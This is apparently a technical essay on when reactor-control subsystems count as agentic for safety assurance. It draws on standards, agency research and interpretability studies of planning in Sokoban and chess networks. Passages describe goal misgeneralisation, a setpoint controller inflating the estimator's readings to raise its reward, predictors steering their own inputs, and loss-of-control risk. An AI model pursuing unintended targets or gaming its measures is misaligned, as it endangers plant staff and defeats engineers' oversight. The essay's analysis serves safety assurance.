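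The European Commission's draft guidelines list detecting worn safety-related parts as an example of a safety function. The maintenance agent doesn't control the reactor, but it could fall within that example if it decides from sensor records when the trip needs attention. It would probably fall outside the example if it only booked tests at intervals set by engineers, even if the underlying language model were the same.

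### Does any scheme test for agency?

These classifications depend on how a component acquired its behavior, whether it keeps learning, what safety role it has, and how much it does without human involvement. None depends on whether the component chooses its outputs for their effects.

TR 5469 comes closest in a table of automation levels. The top level, "autonomy", is reserved for a system that can modify its operating domain or goals without external intervention, control or oversight. The next level down, full automation, is for a system that performs its entire mission without external intervention. The high-temperature trip fits that level, at least until someone has to reset it, and so does the setpoint controller, which can change its policy but not its reward. The table therefore puts the reactor's simplest component at the same level as the one that most clearly pursues an outcome.

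The AI Act's reference to "objectives" does not separate them either. The concentration estimator has an objective in this sense, to match the laboratory's figures, and so does a controller trained to increase profit. The Digital Omnibus does mention "Agentic AI", but only as an undefined example of emerging technology in a list of codes that describe which technologies a notified body is competent to assess. The list has no code for machinery.

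Suppose engineers train two networks to choose the reactor's setpoints, then freeze both. One learned to copy experienced operators, and the other learned by reinforcement which setpoints earned the most profit. If they have the same inputs, outputs and limits, the legal definitions don't distinguish between them, and TR 5469 assigns them the same usage level. However, only the second network was rewarded directly during training for how its setpoints affected the reactor.

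## What does it mean to call a subsystem non-agentic?

Many people would call the reward-trained setpoint network agentic, but not the one trained to copy operators. Whether they are right depends on what agency is, and researchers usually test their answers to that question on a much simpler device, the thermostat.

### The thermostat puzzle

Suppose a thermostat keeps the plant's control room at 20 °C by switching a heater on when the air is colder and off when it is warmer. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) lists four conditions for agency, taken largely from a 2009 account by Barandiaran and colleagues. An agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal.

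The thermostat has a plastic case, closes its own contact, has a target of 20 °C and responds to the air temperature. It seems to meet every condition, yet few people would call it an agent. Either the conditions are too weak, or the thermostat is a very minor kind of agent.

### Explaining behaviour by goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett made agency a matter of which explanation is most useful. People can predict what a thing will do from its physics, from its design, or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, which Dennett calls the intentional stance. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses some of his examples. Supposing that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, while Newton's laws predict the path directly. For a thermostat, the rule "start heating if it is too cold" and the goal "keep the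 room near the target" are about equally simple, so Orseau and colleagues treat it as a borderline case.

They turned this idea into a calculation. A "device" explanation is a rule that leads directly from inputs to outputs. An "agent" explanation consists of a goal and the assumption that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. If both kinds start with equal odds, Bayes' rule gives:

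P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with four coloured balloons as possible goals. The device rules could use only the triangle's last move and the contents of the cell in front of it. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, its moves were about 940 times as probable under the agent explanation as under the device explanation. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was favoured by a factor of more than 200 million. A triangle that took 66 steps to cover a 36-step route was still classified as an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach. One that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device, though an onlooker might have said it wanted to avoid walls.

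On this account, a system can be an agent without learning or looking ahead. One network in the Go-playing program AlphaGo can choose strong moves without searching through possible future moves. A full mechanical description of this network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but we can describe it in a few words by saying "it wants to win at Go". The reactor's setpoint controller would be similar once its parameters are frozen.

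To distinguish the concentration estimator from the controller, engineers have to consider only goals that concern something beyond the component's own output. Otherwise, the comparison could make the estimator look as agent-like as the controller, because the estimator is also a long list of numbers and "match the laboratory's figure" is also a short goal.

### Would it act differently if its actions had other effects?

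In 2023 Kenton and colleagues proposed a causal test for agency, based on whether a system would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently. Suppose an electrician replaces the control room's heater with a cooling unit. The thermostat will still switch the unit on when the room is cold, making the room colder, so the thermostat fails the test. But an engineer ordering a thermostat for the cooling unit would choose one with the opposite rule. If the test covers the design process as well as the installed thermostat, the thermostat passes.

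Trained controllers raise the same difficulty. Suppose a higher setpoint began to cool the reactor instead of heating it. A controller that learns in service would receive less reward and eventually change its policy. A frozen controller would keep its policy, though retraining it on the altered reactor would produce a different one. Retraining the network that copies operators would change nothing if it used the old records. New records would change the network's policy, but only because the operators had adapted.

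*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) points out two practical limits of this test. The test gives only a yes-or-no answer, and someone has to decide beforehand which variables describe the system's mechanisms and which describe ordinary events.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter condition, under which a system can be an agent only if its way of processing information changes in response to its own past activity. The paper does not claim that this is sufficient. The X-15's adaptive controller, which adjusted its own gain, would arguably meet the condition, but a frozen controller that always applies the same rule would not, however skilfully it pursued profit. For safety assurance, the condition merges whether a controller changes its rule with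 whether it can cause harm. These questions are better kept apart, because a controller can push a reactor towards a dangerous temperature without ever changing its rule.

### Autonomy in the standards

The international vocabulary standard for AI, ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), defines agents and autonomy separately. Under its definition, an AI agent is anything automated that reacts to what it senses around it and acts in pursuit of goals, which describes a thermostat almost perfectly. Autonomy is the ability to change one's own domain or goals unaided, the same meaning it has in ISO/IEC TR 5469's table of automation levels. The thermostat lacks autonomy because a person sets the dial, and the setpoint controller lacks it because the company fixed its reward.

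A supplier can therefore truthfully describe a component as "not autonomous" even though it pursues an outcome very effectively. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469, some publications use "levels of autonomy" more loosely, to mean how far a system works without human supervision. In that sense, a high-temperature trip that has run unattended for a year is highly autonomous, although it does not meet the ISO/IEC definition.

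### Agency as a matter of degree

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a paper on the risk of humans losing control of very capable AI, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues describe three pillars of agency. Affordances are the actions open to a system. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome in the environment to another, all else being equal. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge.

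Each pillar of agency comes in degrees, which helps to explain why calling a thermostat an agent seems both defensible and silly. The thermostat has two possible actions, a preference for 20 °C over 15 °C, and almost no knowledge.

Bengio and colleagues argue that removing any one pillar would prevent most kinds of loss of control. A narrow agentic system, such as one that only drives a car, might therefore be safe because it has little knowledge or ability outside its domain, although they warn that several narrow systems could collude. This argument does not cover ordinary industrial accidents, which can happen without any intelligence, as when a heater with a stuck contact starts a fire.

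Their account of preference is also awkward for safety engineers, because under it a sensible precaution can make a network more goal-directed. They do not count an ordinary classifier as goal-directed if its training simply rewards accurate probabilities, but they say it has a preference if its developers artificially give one class twice the weight of another. Suppose a camera image has a 40% probability of showing a person near a robot. If training counts errors on images of people twice as heavily, the ideal network outputs (2 × 0.4) / (2 × 0.4 + 0.6), or 57%. With this precaution, a robot set to stop at 50% would stop.

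The software around a model also matters. Bengio and colleagues say that a language model trained only to predict human text is not goal-directed, but that other software can use it in a goal-directed way by giving it a goal in its input and acting on its output. Engineers could do something similar with a network that predicts yield. A short program could use the network to predict the yield at 62 °C, 64 °C and 66 °C, then apply the temperature with the highest predicted yield. The network would be unchanged, but the network and program together would be choosing a temperature for its effect on yield.

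### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random.

The paper's example is a mouse that can move towards or away from cheese, and the same analysis applies to a heater that can be on or off. Suppose the control room is too cold half the time and too warm the other half. The supposed goal assigns +1 when the heater's action moves the room towards 20 °C and −1 when it doesn't. This heater acts correctly 80% of the time.

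The next step is to work out what behaviour the goal predicts. A clumsy system can still have a goal, so the method does not assume perfect success. For each achievable level of success, it takes the most random behaviour that reaches that level, which avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and competence. Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name. For the heater, each of these behaviours means acting correctly with the same probability *q* whether the room is cold or warm.

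The general formula is:

MEG = max over *π*′ of E[ Σ ( ln *π*′(*d* | inputs) − ln(1/*n*) ) ]

Here *π*′ is one of the predicted behaviours, *d* is the action the system actually took, *n* is the number of actions it could have taken, and the sum runs over all its decisions. E is the average over the system's actual behaviour. The maximum selects the level of competence that best predicts the system.

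For the heater, the best prediction is *q* = 0.8. It gives a probability of 0.8 to the 80% of actions that are correct and 0.2 to the rest:

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50

Random guessing gives ln 0.5, or −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19 nats, where a nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms. For a perfect heater, the prediction is certain, so the score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

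| Share of actions that are correct | MEG (nats) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 95% | 0.49 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

The last row is a heater wired backwards. It heats a warm room and lets a cold one get colder, yet it scores as high as a perfect heater. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because the score reflects how unlikely it is that the system's performance was an accident. They note that making the score negative for worse-than-random performance would separate the two cases.

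The maximum MEG score also grows with the number of decisions and options. A thermostat that makes one on-off decision a minute could score up to 998 nats in a day, while a controller that makes a single choice among 100 valve positions could score at most 4.6. MEG detects goal-directedness, but it does not measure whether the goal is harmful or how much damage the system could do in reaching it.

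The experiments used a simulated grid with a cliff along one edge. As a policy became more random, its score fell towards zero. Widening the target from one square to four also lowered the score of the best policy for the stated goal, because reaching an easier target is weaker evidence of pursuing it. But that policy always headed for the nearest target squares, so it still scored highly for the narrower goal of reaching those.

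Something similar could happen in the reactor. If the stated goal is to stay between 56 °C and 66 °C, almost any sensible behaviour will meet it, so a controller will score low for that goal. But if the controller steers to 66 °C whenever it can, it will score high for that narrower goal. Engineers should therefore test for goals more specific than the stated one.

MEG is still far from a routine plant test. It requires trying different policies in the system's environment, which for a reactor means using a simulator. MacDermott and colleagues ran only small experiments and warn that the calculation may be impractical for large systems.

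### Outcomes that a system cannot influence

Suppose someone cuts the wire between the thermostat and the heater. The thermostat still clicks on and off at the right temperatures, but nothing it does affects the room. Every possible behaviour now achieves the goal equally well, so the most random behaviour at that level of success is a coin toss. Predictions based on the goal are therefore no better than guessing, and the score is zero. MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system always scores zero for an outcome that its decisions cannot influence.

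In shadow mode, the concentration estimator scores zero for the time at which operators release a batch if its estimates go only to a file that nobody reads until that batch is over. However, the theorem applies to the causal diagram that the engineers drew, so the zero may be wrong for the plant if operators can see the estimates on a spare screen and the diagram leaves that out.

Once operators act on the estimates, the score can mislead in the other direction. Accurate estimates lead operators to release batches at the right time, but we would also expect accurate estimates from an estimator whose goal was timely release. An accurate estimator could therefore score highly for that goal even if its training rewarded only agreement with the laboratory.

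Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object to how this approach handles unreachable goals. In a grid with no cheese, every route is equally good, so a mouse wandering at random is indistinguishable from one pursuing cheese as well as possible. They acknowledge that the formula gives zero here, but point out that zero is also the highest score possible in that grid, so all behaviours count as equally goal-directed.

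The arithmetic is correct. For an engineer, though, zero means only that the observations contain no evidence of goal pursuit, not that they show there is none. The disconnected thermostat, for example, would control the room's temperature again as soon as someone repaired the wire.

A low score can also come from measuring the wrong outcome. A setpoint controller that has learned to inflate the estimator's readings might score low on true yield but very high on the reading. However, if engineers count a component's own outputs as outcomes and allow any goal, every deterministic component gets the maximum score, including a thermostat stuck in the "on" position, which would count as perfectly pursuing the goal of being on.

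### Does agency depend on the observer?

Abel and colleagues argue that nobody can say whether a system has agency without first making several choices, which they call a reference frame. All four conditions that the thermostat seemed to meet depend on such choices.

The boundary of a thermostat can be drawn to include the heater or leave it out, and that of a neural network to include every layer or only the last few. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables appear in the causal diagram, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledged about their own test. Whether it has goals depends on which goals count as meaningful, since one can say that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. Behaviour alone cannot determine what a system is pursuing, because a reward function that assigns zero to every outcome fits any behaviour.

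Abel and colleagues cite Zadeh's 1963 point that every system is adaptive with respect to something. The useful question is therefore what a system adapts to. The thermostat's output changes with the temperature, but its rule stays fixed. The distinction between fixed-function and learning components also depends on which changes count. A PID controller, for example, is fixed-function only if changes in its accumulated error do not count as changes in its behaviour.

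Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work. Kagan and colleagues reject the conclusion because it would make agency a property of the observer's perspective, not an objective feature of the system. But choices of perspective are hard to avoid even in their own classification, which lists "classical on/off thermostats" among systems with no memory and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also just switch on and off, among systems with memory.

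Rajcic and Søgaard go further and conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. In their view, a score shows only how well a system fits the model used to describe it. One reason is that goals can be more or less specific. A controller might be aiming for 60 °C in the vessel, a sensor reading of 60 °C, good product or profit, and in normal operation all four lead to the same actions. Another reason is that the usual models cover a single decision-maker. If an operator and a controller each respond to what they expect from the other, the calculation soon becomes unmanageable.

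Rajcic and Søgaard also tested whether goals can be detected inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained another classifier to tell from a network's parameters which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goals, because sorting points into classes is not pursuing an outcome. The classifier also received only the raw parameters, with no data from the networks running, and Rajcic and Søgaard concede that its design may have contributed to the failure.

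### Stating the frame

An engineer can accept most of this and still use the concept. Many engineering quantities depend on a frame. The trip's probability of failure depends on how often the plant tests it, and the estimator's depends on which raw materials the plant uses. Neither figure is a matter of taste, because others can check it once engineers state the conditions. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves are open to using goal-directedness measures in practice if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings.

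For agency, engineers have to state the boundary, the outcomes and the time span.

Where assessors draw the subsystem's boundary determines whether they assess the network that predicts yield alone or together with the program that picks the temperature with the best predicted yield. An assessment of the network alone is not evidence about the combination.

The outcomes should come from the plant's hazard analysis. For the setpoint controller, they would include the vessel's temperature, the amount of unreacted material and the number of demands on the trip. They should also include the estimator's reading, because the controller can increase its reward by distorting it.

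The time span matters because a low setpoint that looks cautious over ten minutes may, over a whole batch, be a way of saving up unreacted material for a hotter and more profitable finish. Engineers don't always have to observe the distant outcome, though. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if all of a system's influence on a later outcome passes through certain intermediate quantities, the system scores at least as highly for those quantities as for the later outcome. Measurements at the end of each batch would therefore reveal a controller that pursues annual profit, provided that they captured everything through which it affects later profit, including the scale building up in the cooling jacket.

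Engineers should fix all three before running any tests. Otherwise a supplier could pick the frame that gives the most convenient answer, for example by listing only outcomes that the component cannot influence, which guarantees a score of zero.

### A working definition

For safety assurance, a subsystem is non-agentic if it does not select its outputs for the sake of their effects on the world. This classification is relative to a stated boundary, set of outcomes, and time span.

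A subsystem gives an output "for the sake of" an effect if that effect helps to explain why it gives that output and not another. The selection can happen while the subsystem is running, if it compares the likely results of several options, or earlier, if training favoured outputs that had good results. The boundary for a trained component therefore includes its training.

The system boundary excludes engineers who write a rule themselves, because a reviewer can read the rule and check it against its stated purpose. This choice makes the thermostat non-agentic, even though it is strongly goal-directed towards 20 °C. Someone who counted the engineer as part of the system would call the thermostat agentic with respect to room temperature. The safety case would be the same either way, because a reviewer can read the target temperature on the dial.

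Over the span of one batch, the definition gives these answers for the reactor:

| Subsystem | Boundary | Outcomes | Agentic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID temperature controller | The controller | Vessel temperature | No, though strongly goal-directed |
| Frozen concentration estimator | Network and training | Vessel temperature, time of release | No, if it only learned to match the laboratory |
| Yield network with a program that applies the best predicted temperature | Network, training and program | Yield | Yes |
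| Setpoint controller trained by reinforcement, then frozen | Network and training | Yield, steam use | Yes |
| Setpoint network trained to copy operators | Network and training | Yield, steam use | Uncertain |
| Recipe and maintenance agent | Model, training, tools and the software that runs it | Completion of its assigned tasks | Yes |

A component marked "no" in the table can still be unsafe. For example, an estimator that reads too high is dangerous no matter what causes the error.

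It is uncertain whether the network that copies operators is agentic. Its training compared its setpoints only with the operators' records, never with what happened in the reactor. Such training is consequence-invariant, which means the effects of the model's deployed outputs never influence which model the developers end up with. But the operators chose their setpoints for their effects, and Bengio and colleagues warn that a model trained to imitate people may also reproduce their goals. The network is non-agentic if it has only learned which setpoint usually goes with which readings, and agentic if it has learned to weigh results as the operators did. Researchers have found signs of planning inside some networks that nobody explicitly trained to plan.

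## Can a narrow network plan or steer its surroundings?

The best-studied case of unprompted planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one stands on a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues trained a neural network to play Sokoban and then looked for plans inside it (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

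The network is very narrow. It takes the layout of an 8 × 8 grid as input and outputs one of four moves. It learned by model-free reinforcement learning, so it had no explicit model of the game and no search program. Its parameters stayed fixed after training.

### Reading a plan and changing it

Bush and colleagues count a system as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. They looked for such sequences with linear probes. A probe is a small formula, trained separately, that estimates one fact from a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. For each square, the probe was trained to predict whether the next box to leave would move up, down, left or right, or whether no box would leave. The network has 32 activations per square in each of its three layers, so a probe that reads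 one square in one layer needs only 160 weights, too few for the probe to solve the puzzle itself.

For comparison, they trained the same probes on the board instead of the activations. The scores below are F1, which are lowered by both wrong answers and missed ones, and 1 is perfect. The ranges cover the four directions and, for the network, all three layers.

| Fact to predict | Area the probe reads | From the network | From the board alone |
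|---|---|---|---|
| Direction a box will leave a square | That square | 0.80–0.93 | 0–0.31 |
| Direction a box will leave a square | 3 × 3 squares | 0.92–0.94 | 0.40–0.42 |
| Direction the player will enter a square | That square | 0.72–0.84 | 0–0.23 |
| Direction the player will enter a square | 3 × 3 squares | 0.85–0.87 | 0.33–0.35 |

A network might contain this information without using it, so Bush and colleagues also changed the activations. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short path or a long one, and the network normally took the short one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations along the short path, and its weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long path. If the network used these activations as its plan, it should take the long path and still solve the level. Depending on the layer, it did so in 90% to 99% of cases,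 compared with 28% to 34% when they added random weights of similar size. In another 200 levels, they tried to redirect a box in the same way and succeeded in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% with random weights.

Extra computing time also helped. In 200 levels where the obvious first push blocks a corridor, the network failed every time if it had to move at once, but solved most of them if it had to stand still for a few steps first. In similar levels, the probes showed a route growing backwards from the far end of the corridor during the pause, and then the planned first push changed.

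### Plans without an obvious search

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a network of the same type, with 1.29 million parameters, on harder levels. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Changing the plan was more difficult. Interventions redirected a box 49% of the time, or 83% counting success in any of the three alternative directions. They seemed to fail mainly when the new direction would have trapped the box. Interventions on the player's route, which had worked well in the handmade levels, succeeded only 7% of the time.

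They define search more strictly than planning, requiring a system to generate several plans, estimate their values, and choose the best. They found no sign of such a comparison, but they have low confidence in that negative result.

The network also sometimes walked in circles early in a level, even though every step reduced its reward. Making it stand still for six steps first removed about 75% of these early circles, which suggests that circling gave the network time to improve its plan. An engineer would probably report similar behavior in a valve controller as a fault.

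*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later traced part of the mechanism. Routes grow one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Obstacles add negative values that spread back along a blocked route and erase its last few steps, so that an alternative can grow. Where routes conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Whether this counts as search depends on whether competition between routes counts as comparing plans. For safety, that label matters less than the finding that a frozen network's next move can depend on its prediction of where the boxes will go dozens of steps later.

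### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. They used 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. From the network's activations, a probe could predict with 92% accuracy the player's best next move after the opponent's reply. The researchers then took the square where that later move would land and replaced its activations with those from a slightly altered position. This lowered the odds of the correct first move, on average by enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. They chose the puzzles to favour look-ahead, so the results do not show how often the network uses it.

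*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports traces of moves up to the seventh in a sequence, counting both players' moves, though the probe was much less accurate that far ahead. The effect varied greatly between types of position. The paper also reports evidence that the network represents alternative lines of play.

But a network can look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which the network's middle layers favoured the right move but its final output did not. The look-ahead was working normally, but later layers shifted towards safer, quieter moves. Adjusting the activations against that preference recovered the correct answer in 71.7% of the puzzles. Engineers therefore can't predict what a network will do just by finding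 a planning mechanism in it, and its outputs may not reveal everything it can compute.

Leela's training is relevant to the reactor network that copies operators because Leela also learns to choose moves by imitation. For each position, the chess network learns to match how often the search program tried each move. The comparison is imperfect, because Leela also learns to predict who will win, and its own predictions guide the search it copies. Still, its training shows that imitating a planner can produce look-ahead. A network that copies operators who mostly follow a written recipe is less likely to develop look-ahead, because it can predict their choices without it.

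### Competent pursuit of the wrong target

A trained policy can also steer towards an outcome nobody intended. In goal misgeneralisation, a policy keeps its skills under new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Unlike reward hacking, this can happen even if the reward correctly measures what the designers want.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. In the video game CoinRun, the player avoids obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin, which during training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the network still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin. Going right and getting the coin had always earned the same reward, so nothing in training favoured one goal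 over the other. In another game, the reward came from opening chests, each of which needed a key, and keys were scarce during training. When keys were plentiful, the network often collected them all before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless.

More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in only 2% of training levels greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the network to find them anywhere. But engineers have to know which feature to vary, and rare variations may have little effect on the average reward, just as the few blocked-jacket batches had little effect on the estimator's average error.

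*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training for the worst case instead of the average. Regret is the gap between the best achievable reward in an environment and the reward the policy gets there. Minimising the largest regret makes rare environments matter as much as common ones. In simulated grid worlds, regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary randomisation, though they did not always find the policy that minimises the largest regret.

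More recent work suggests that unintended targets are fairly consistent. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then offered them unfamiliar pairs of objects. Across 108 networks, a single score for each object correctly predicted which of two objects a network would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, whereas a maze network in Langosco and colleagues' experiments had favoured colour 89% of the time, so it is hard to guess which feature a network will learn to target.

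Brown and Young also found that preferences from a first stage of training persisted after a second stage with a different target. If a plant retrains its setpoint controller for a new product, some of the old target may remain and show up only in conditions that neither round of training covered.

Suppose a thicker mixture always meant more product in the reactor's simulator, so the setpoint controller learned to increase the load on the stirrer. If a new raw material then formed a thick by-product at high temperatures, the controller would skilfully make the by-product to increase the load. The concentration estimator also uses the stirrer load, so it might wrongly report a good yield. Freezing the controller would not help, because it would already have learned the wrong target.

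### A predictor that changes what it predicts

The estimator takes no actions, but operators act on its estimates, and their actions affect the batches it has to estimate. This is an example of auto-induced distributional shift, a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020, *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*). Such a shift can be welcome, as when a good collision warning makes collisions rarer. The risk is that training favours predictors that make the world easier to predict.

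In the simplest experiment, a predictor repeatedly guesses two random numbers, A and B. Both average zero, so the most accurate guess for each is zero. But if the guess for B exceeds 0.5, A will be exactly zero at the next step. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. A predictor that always guesses zero has an average squared error of 1 on each number, or 2 in total. One that guesses just over 0.5 for B has an error of about 1.25 on B and none on A. It lowers its total error by making a less accurate guess for B that controls A.

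Ordinary training did not produce this. After each step, it adjusts the guesses to reduce the error on that step, where a guess of 0.5 always gives a larger error than a guess of zero. The benefit of guessing 0.5 comes one step later, and the adjustment does not link it to that earlier guess.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many predictors train in parallel. At regular intervals, copies of the best 20% replace the worst 20%, and the software randomly alters settings such as the learning rate. A predictor that happens to drift above 0.5 now scores better and gets copied. With large populations, the predictors often ended up controlling A, even though the error measure and the rule for adjusting each predictor were the same as before.

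A learner can also come to pursue later reward without selection between competing learners. In a related test, a standard reinforcement learning method meant to maximize only immediate reward learned to sacrifice it for later reward in 10 of 30 runs. This happened only from a specially chosen starting point.

One remedy is to move the predictors between separate copies of the environment, so that none benefits from its own earlier influence. This largely worked in the simple tests but not in a simulated news recommender, where selection made the predictions accurate sooner but also made readers' interests change faster and further.

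A supplier could create the same effect by hand. Suppose it runs slightly different estimators at many plants and each month keeps the versions that best match the laboratory results. An unbiased version has a typical error of 3 percentage points, because batches end at varied concentrations. Another version reads 2 points low, so operators heat the batches longer and hotter until nearly all of them react fully. These batches are easier to predict, and the random error falls to 1 point. The biased version's typical error is therefore √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2 points, so the supplier keeps it. The hotter batches place more demands on the trip, although neither the supplier nor the network planned them.

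The pressure is much weaker when a plant retrains one estimator each year on stored records. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, population-based training produced the effect only when the population was large enough and selection was frequent.

### Planning ability and reach

The Sokoban results show that a frozen network limited to one task can still plan. But the network plans only over its board. It has no input about the computer it runs on, and its training rewarded nothing outside the game. When Bush and colleagues gave it levels without a player, it still formed routes for boxes it could not push. How far ahead a network computes therefore does not determine what its outputs can affect.

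The reactor's setpoint controller has only one output, but it affects the temperature, the amount of unreacted material, the scale in the cooling jacket and the estimator's readings. If the controller can plan, random testing may badly underestimate the risk. Suppose a batch becomes dangerous only if the first six setpoints all fall in the coldest of five bands and the controller then heats the batch quickly. Random choices would produce that cold start in one of 15,625 batches on average. A controller that had learned to aim for a profitable hot finish might produce the cold start in every batch. Engineers should check the worst sequence of setpoints that the limits allow.

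How each component acquired its behaviour gives some indication of whether it could contain search, in the broad sense of comparing possible courses of action:

| Component | Could it contain search? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| High-temperature trip | No | Its complete logic is on the wiring diagram |
| PID temperature controller | No | It computes one written formula |
| Concentration estimator | Very unlikely | Matching laboratory results doesn't require comparing actions, though selection on live results could still make it steer the plant |
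| Setpoint network that copies operators | Possibly | Look-ahead could help it predict the operators' choices |
| Setpoint controller trained by reinforcement | Plausibly | Its rewards depend on delayed effects, as in Sokoban |
| Yield network with a program that picks the best temperature | Yes, in the program | The program openly compares the options |
| Recipe and maintenance agent | Yes | It can write and compare plans before using its tools |

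A network that controls a reactor could plausibly learn to plan, but this is not necessarily probable. A reactor with one slowly changing temperature may be simple enough to control with a good rule of thumb, and reinforcement learning could produce that rule instead.

### Controllers that plan openly

Process plants have used planning controllers since the 1970s. In model-predictive control, software uses a model of the plant to compare possible sequences of actions, applies the first step of the best one, and then plans again from new measurements.

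Suppose the reactor is at 58 °C, the target is 60 °C and the limit is 61 °C. According to the model, full heat raises the temperature by 1 °C in the first ten minutes and another 3 °C in the next ten, and half heat has half the effect.

| Heater | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 58 °C | 58 °C | 8 |
| Half | 58.5 °C | 60 °C | 2.25 |
| Full | 59 °C | 62 °C, over the limit | 5 |

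The controller sets the heat to half, and ten minutes later it repeats the calculation. It selects its output based on the effect on the temperature, so it is agentic under the working definition used for the reactor. Yet engineers assure such controllers conventionally, with tested models, fixed limits and independent trips.

This is a good argument against treating planning as a hazard in itself. It is weaker support for learned planners, because a reviewer can read a model-predictive controller's target, model, limits and planning horizon, whereas in a learned planner these may be spread across the parameters. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 of the Sokoban network's channels, the sets of activations in which it stores information, and could not interpret 21 of them. The CoinRun network's target became clear only when someone moved the coin.

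Trips and fixed limits work equally well for both kinds of controller because they do not require engineers to interpret the controller. Where engineers cannot show that the limits are sufficient, they can use a model-predictive controller in which a neural network supplies only the model of the plant. Engineers can still read the target and limits, but the controller tends to choose settings for which the network overestimates the yield.

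## What evidence would justify treating a subsystem as non-agentic?

An assessor who accepts that a component is non-agentic can skip some tests, so the supplier should have to justify that label. No published standard appears to specify how to do this. Existing documents mostly define agents or explain how to manage them. OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* lists the features most common in definitions of agentic AI. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency tells government bodies how to control an agentic system's memory, tools and data flows. The US standards institute NIST began an initiative on AI agents in early 2026, but ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* lists its priorities as industry standards, shared protocols, and agents' security and identity.

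Engineers therefore have to build the case from methods developed for other purposes. For the reactor's concentration estimator, the main claim would be that, over one batch, it does not select its outputs for their effects on the vessel's temperature, the amount of unreacted material, the time of release or the number of demands on the trip. Seven premises can support this claim.

| Premise | What it says | Main evidence | Kind of evidence |
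|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Engineers have listed every input and output | Wiring and network records, compared with recorded traffic | Design |
| No learning | The parameters do not change in service | Integrity checks on the installed files | Design, with a continuing check |
| Memory | The component stores no more than its function needs | Code review and replayed inputs | Design and testing |
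| Training | Downstream effects never influenced which version was installed | Training code, data and selection records | Design |
| Reach | Outputs can influence only named variables, within limits | Separately enforced limits | Design |
| Altered consequences | The component does not adjust when its outputs have different effects | Trials in a simulator | Testing |
| Inspection | Inspectors found no planning inside, where training makes planning plausible | Probes and changes to activations | Testing |

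The training record, the altered-consequence trials and the inspection are direct evidence of whether the component selects outputs for their effects. The boundary and the integrity checks keep that evidence applicable to the installed component. Limits on memory and reach mainly reduce the damage if the component is wrongly labelled non-agentic.

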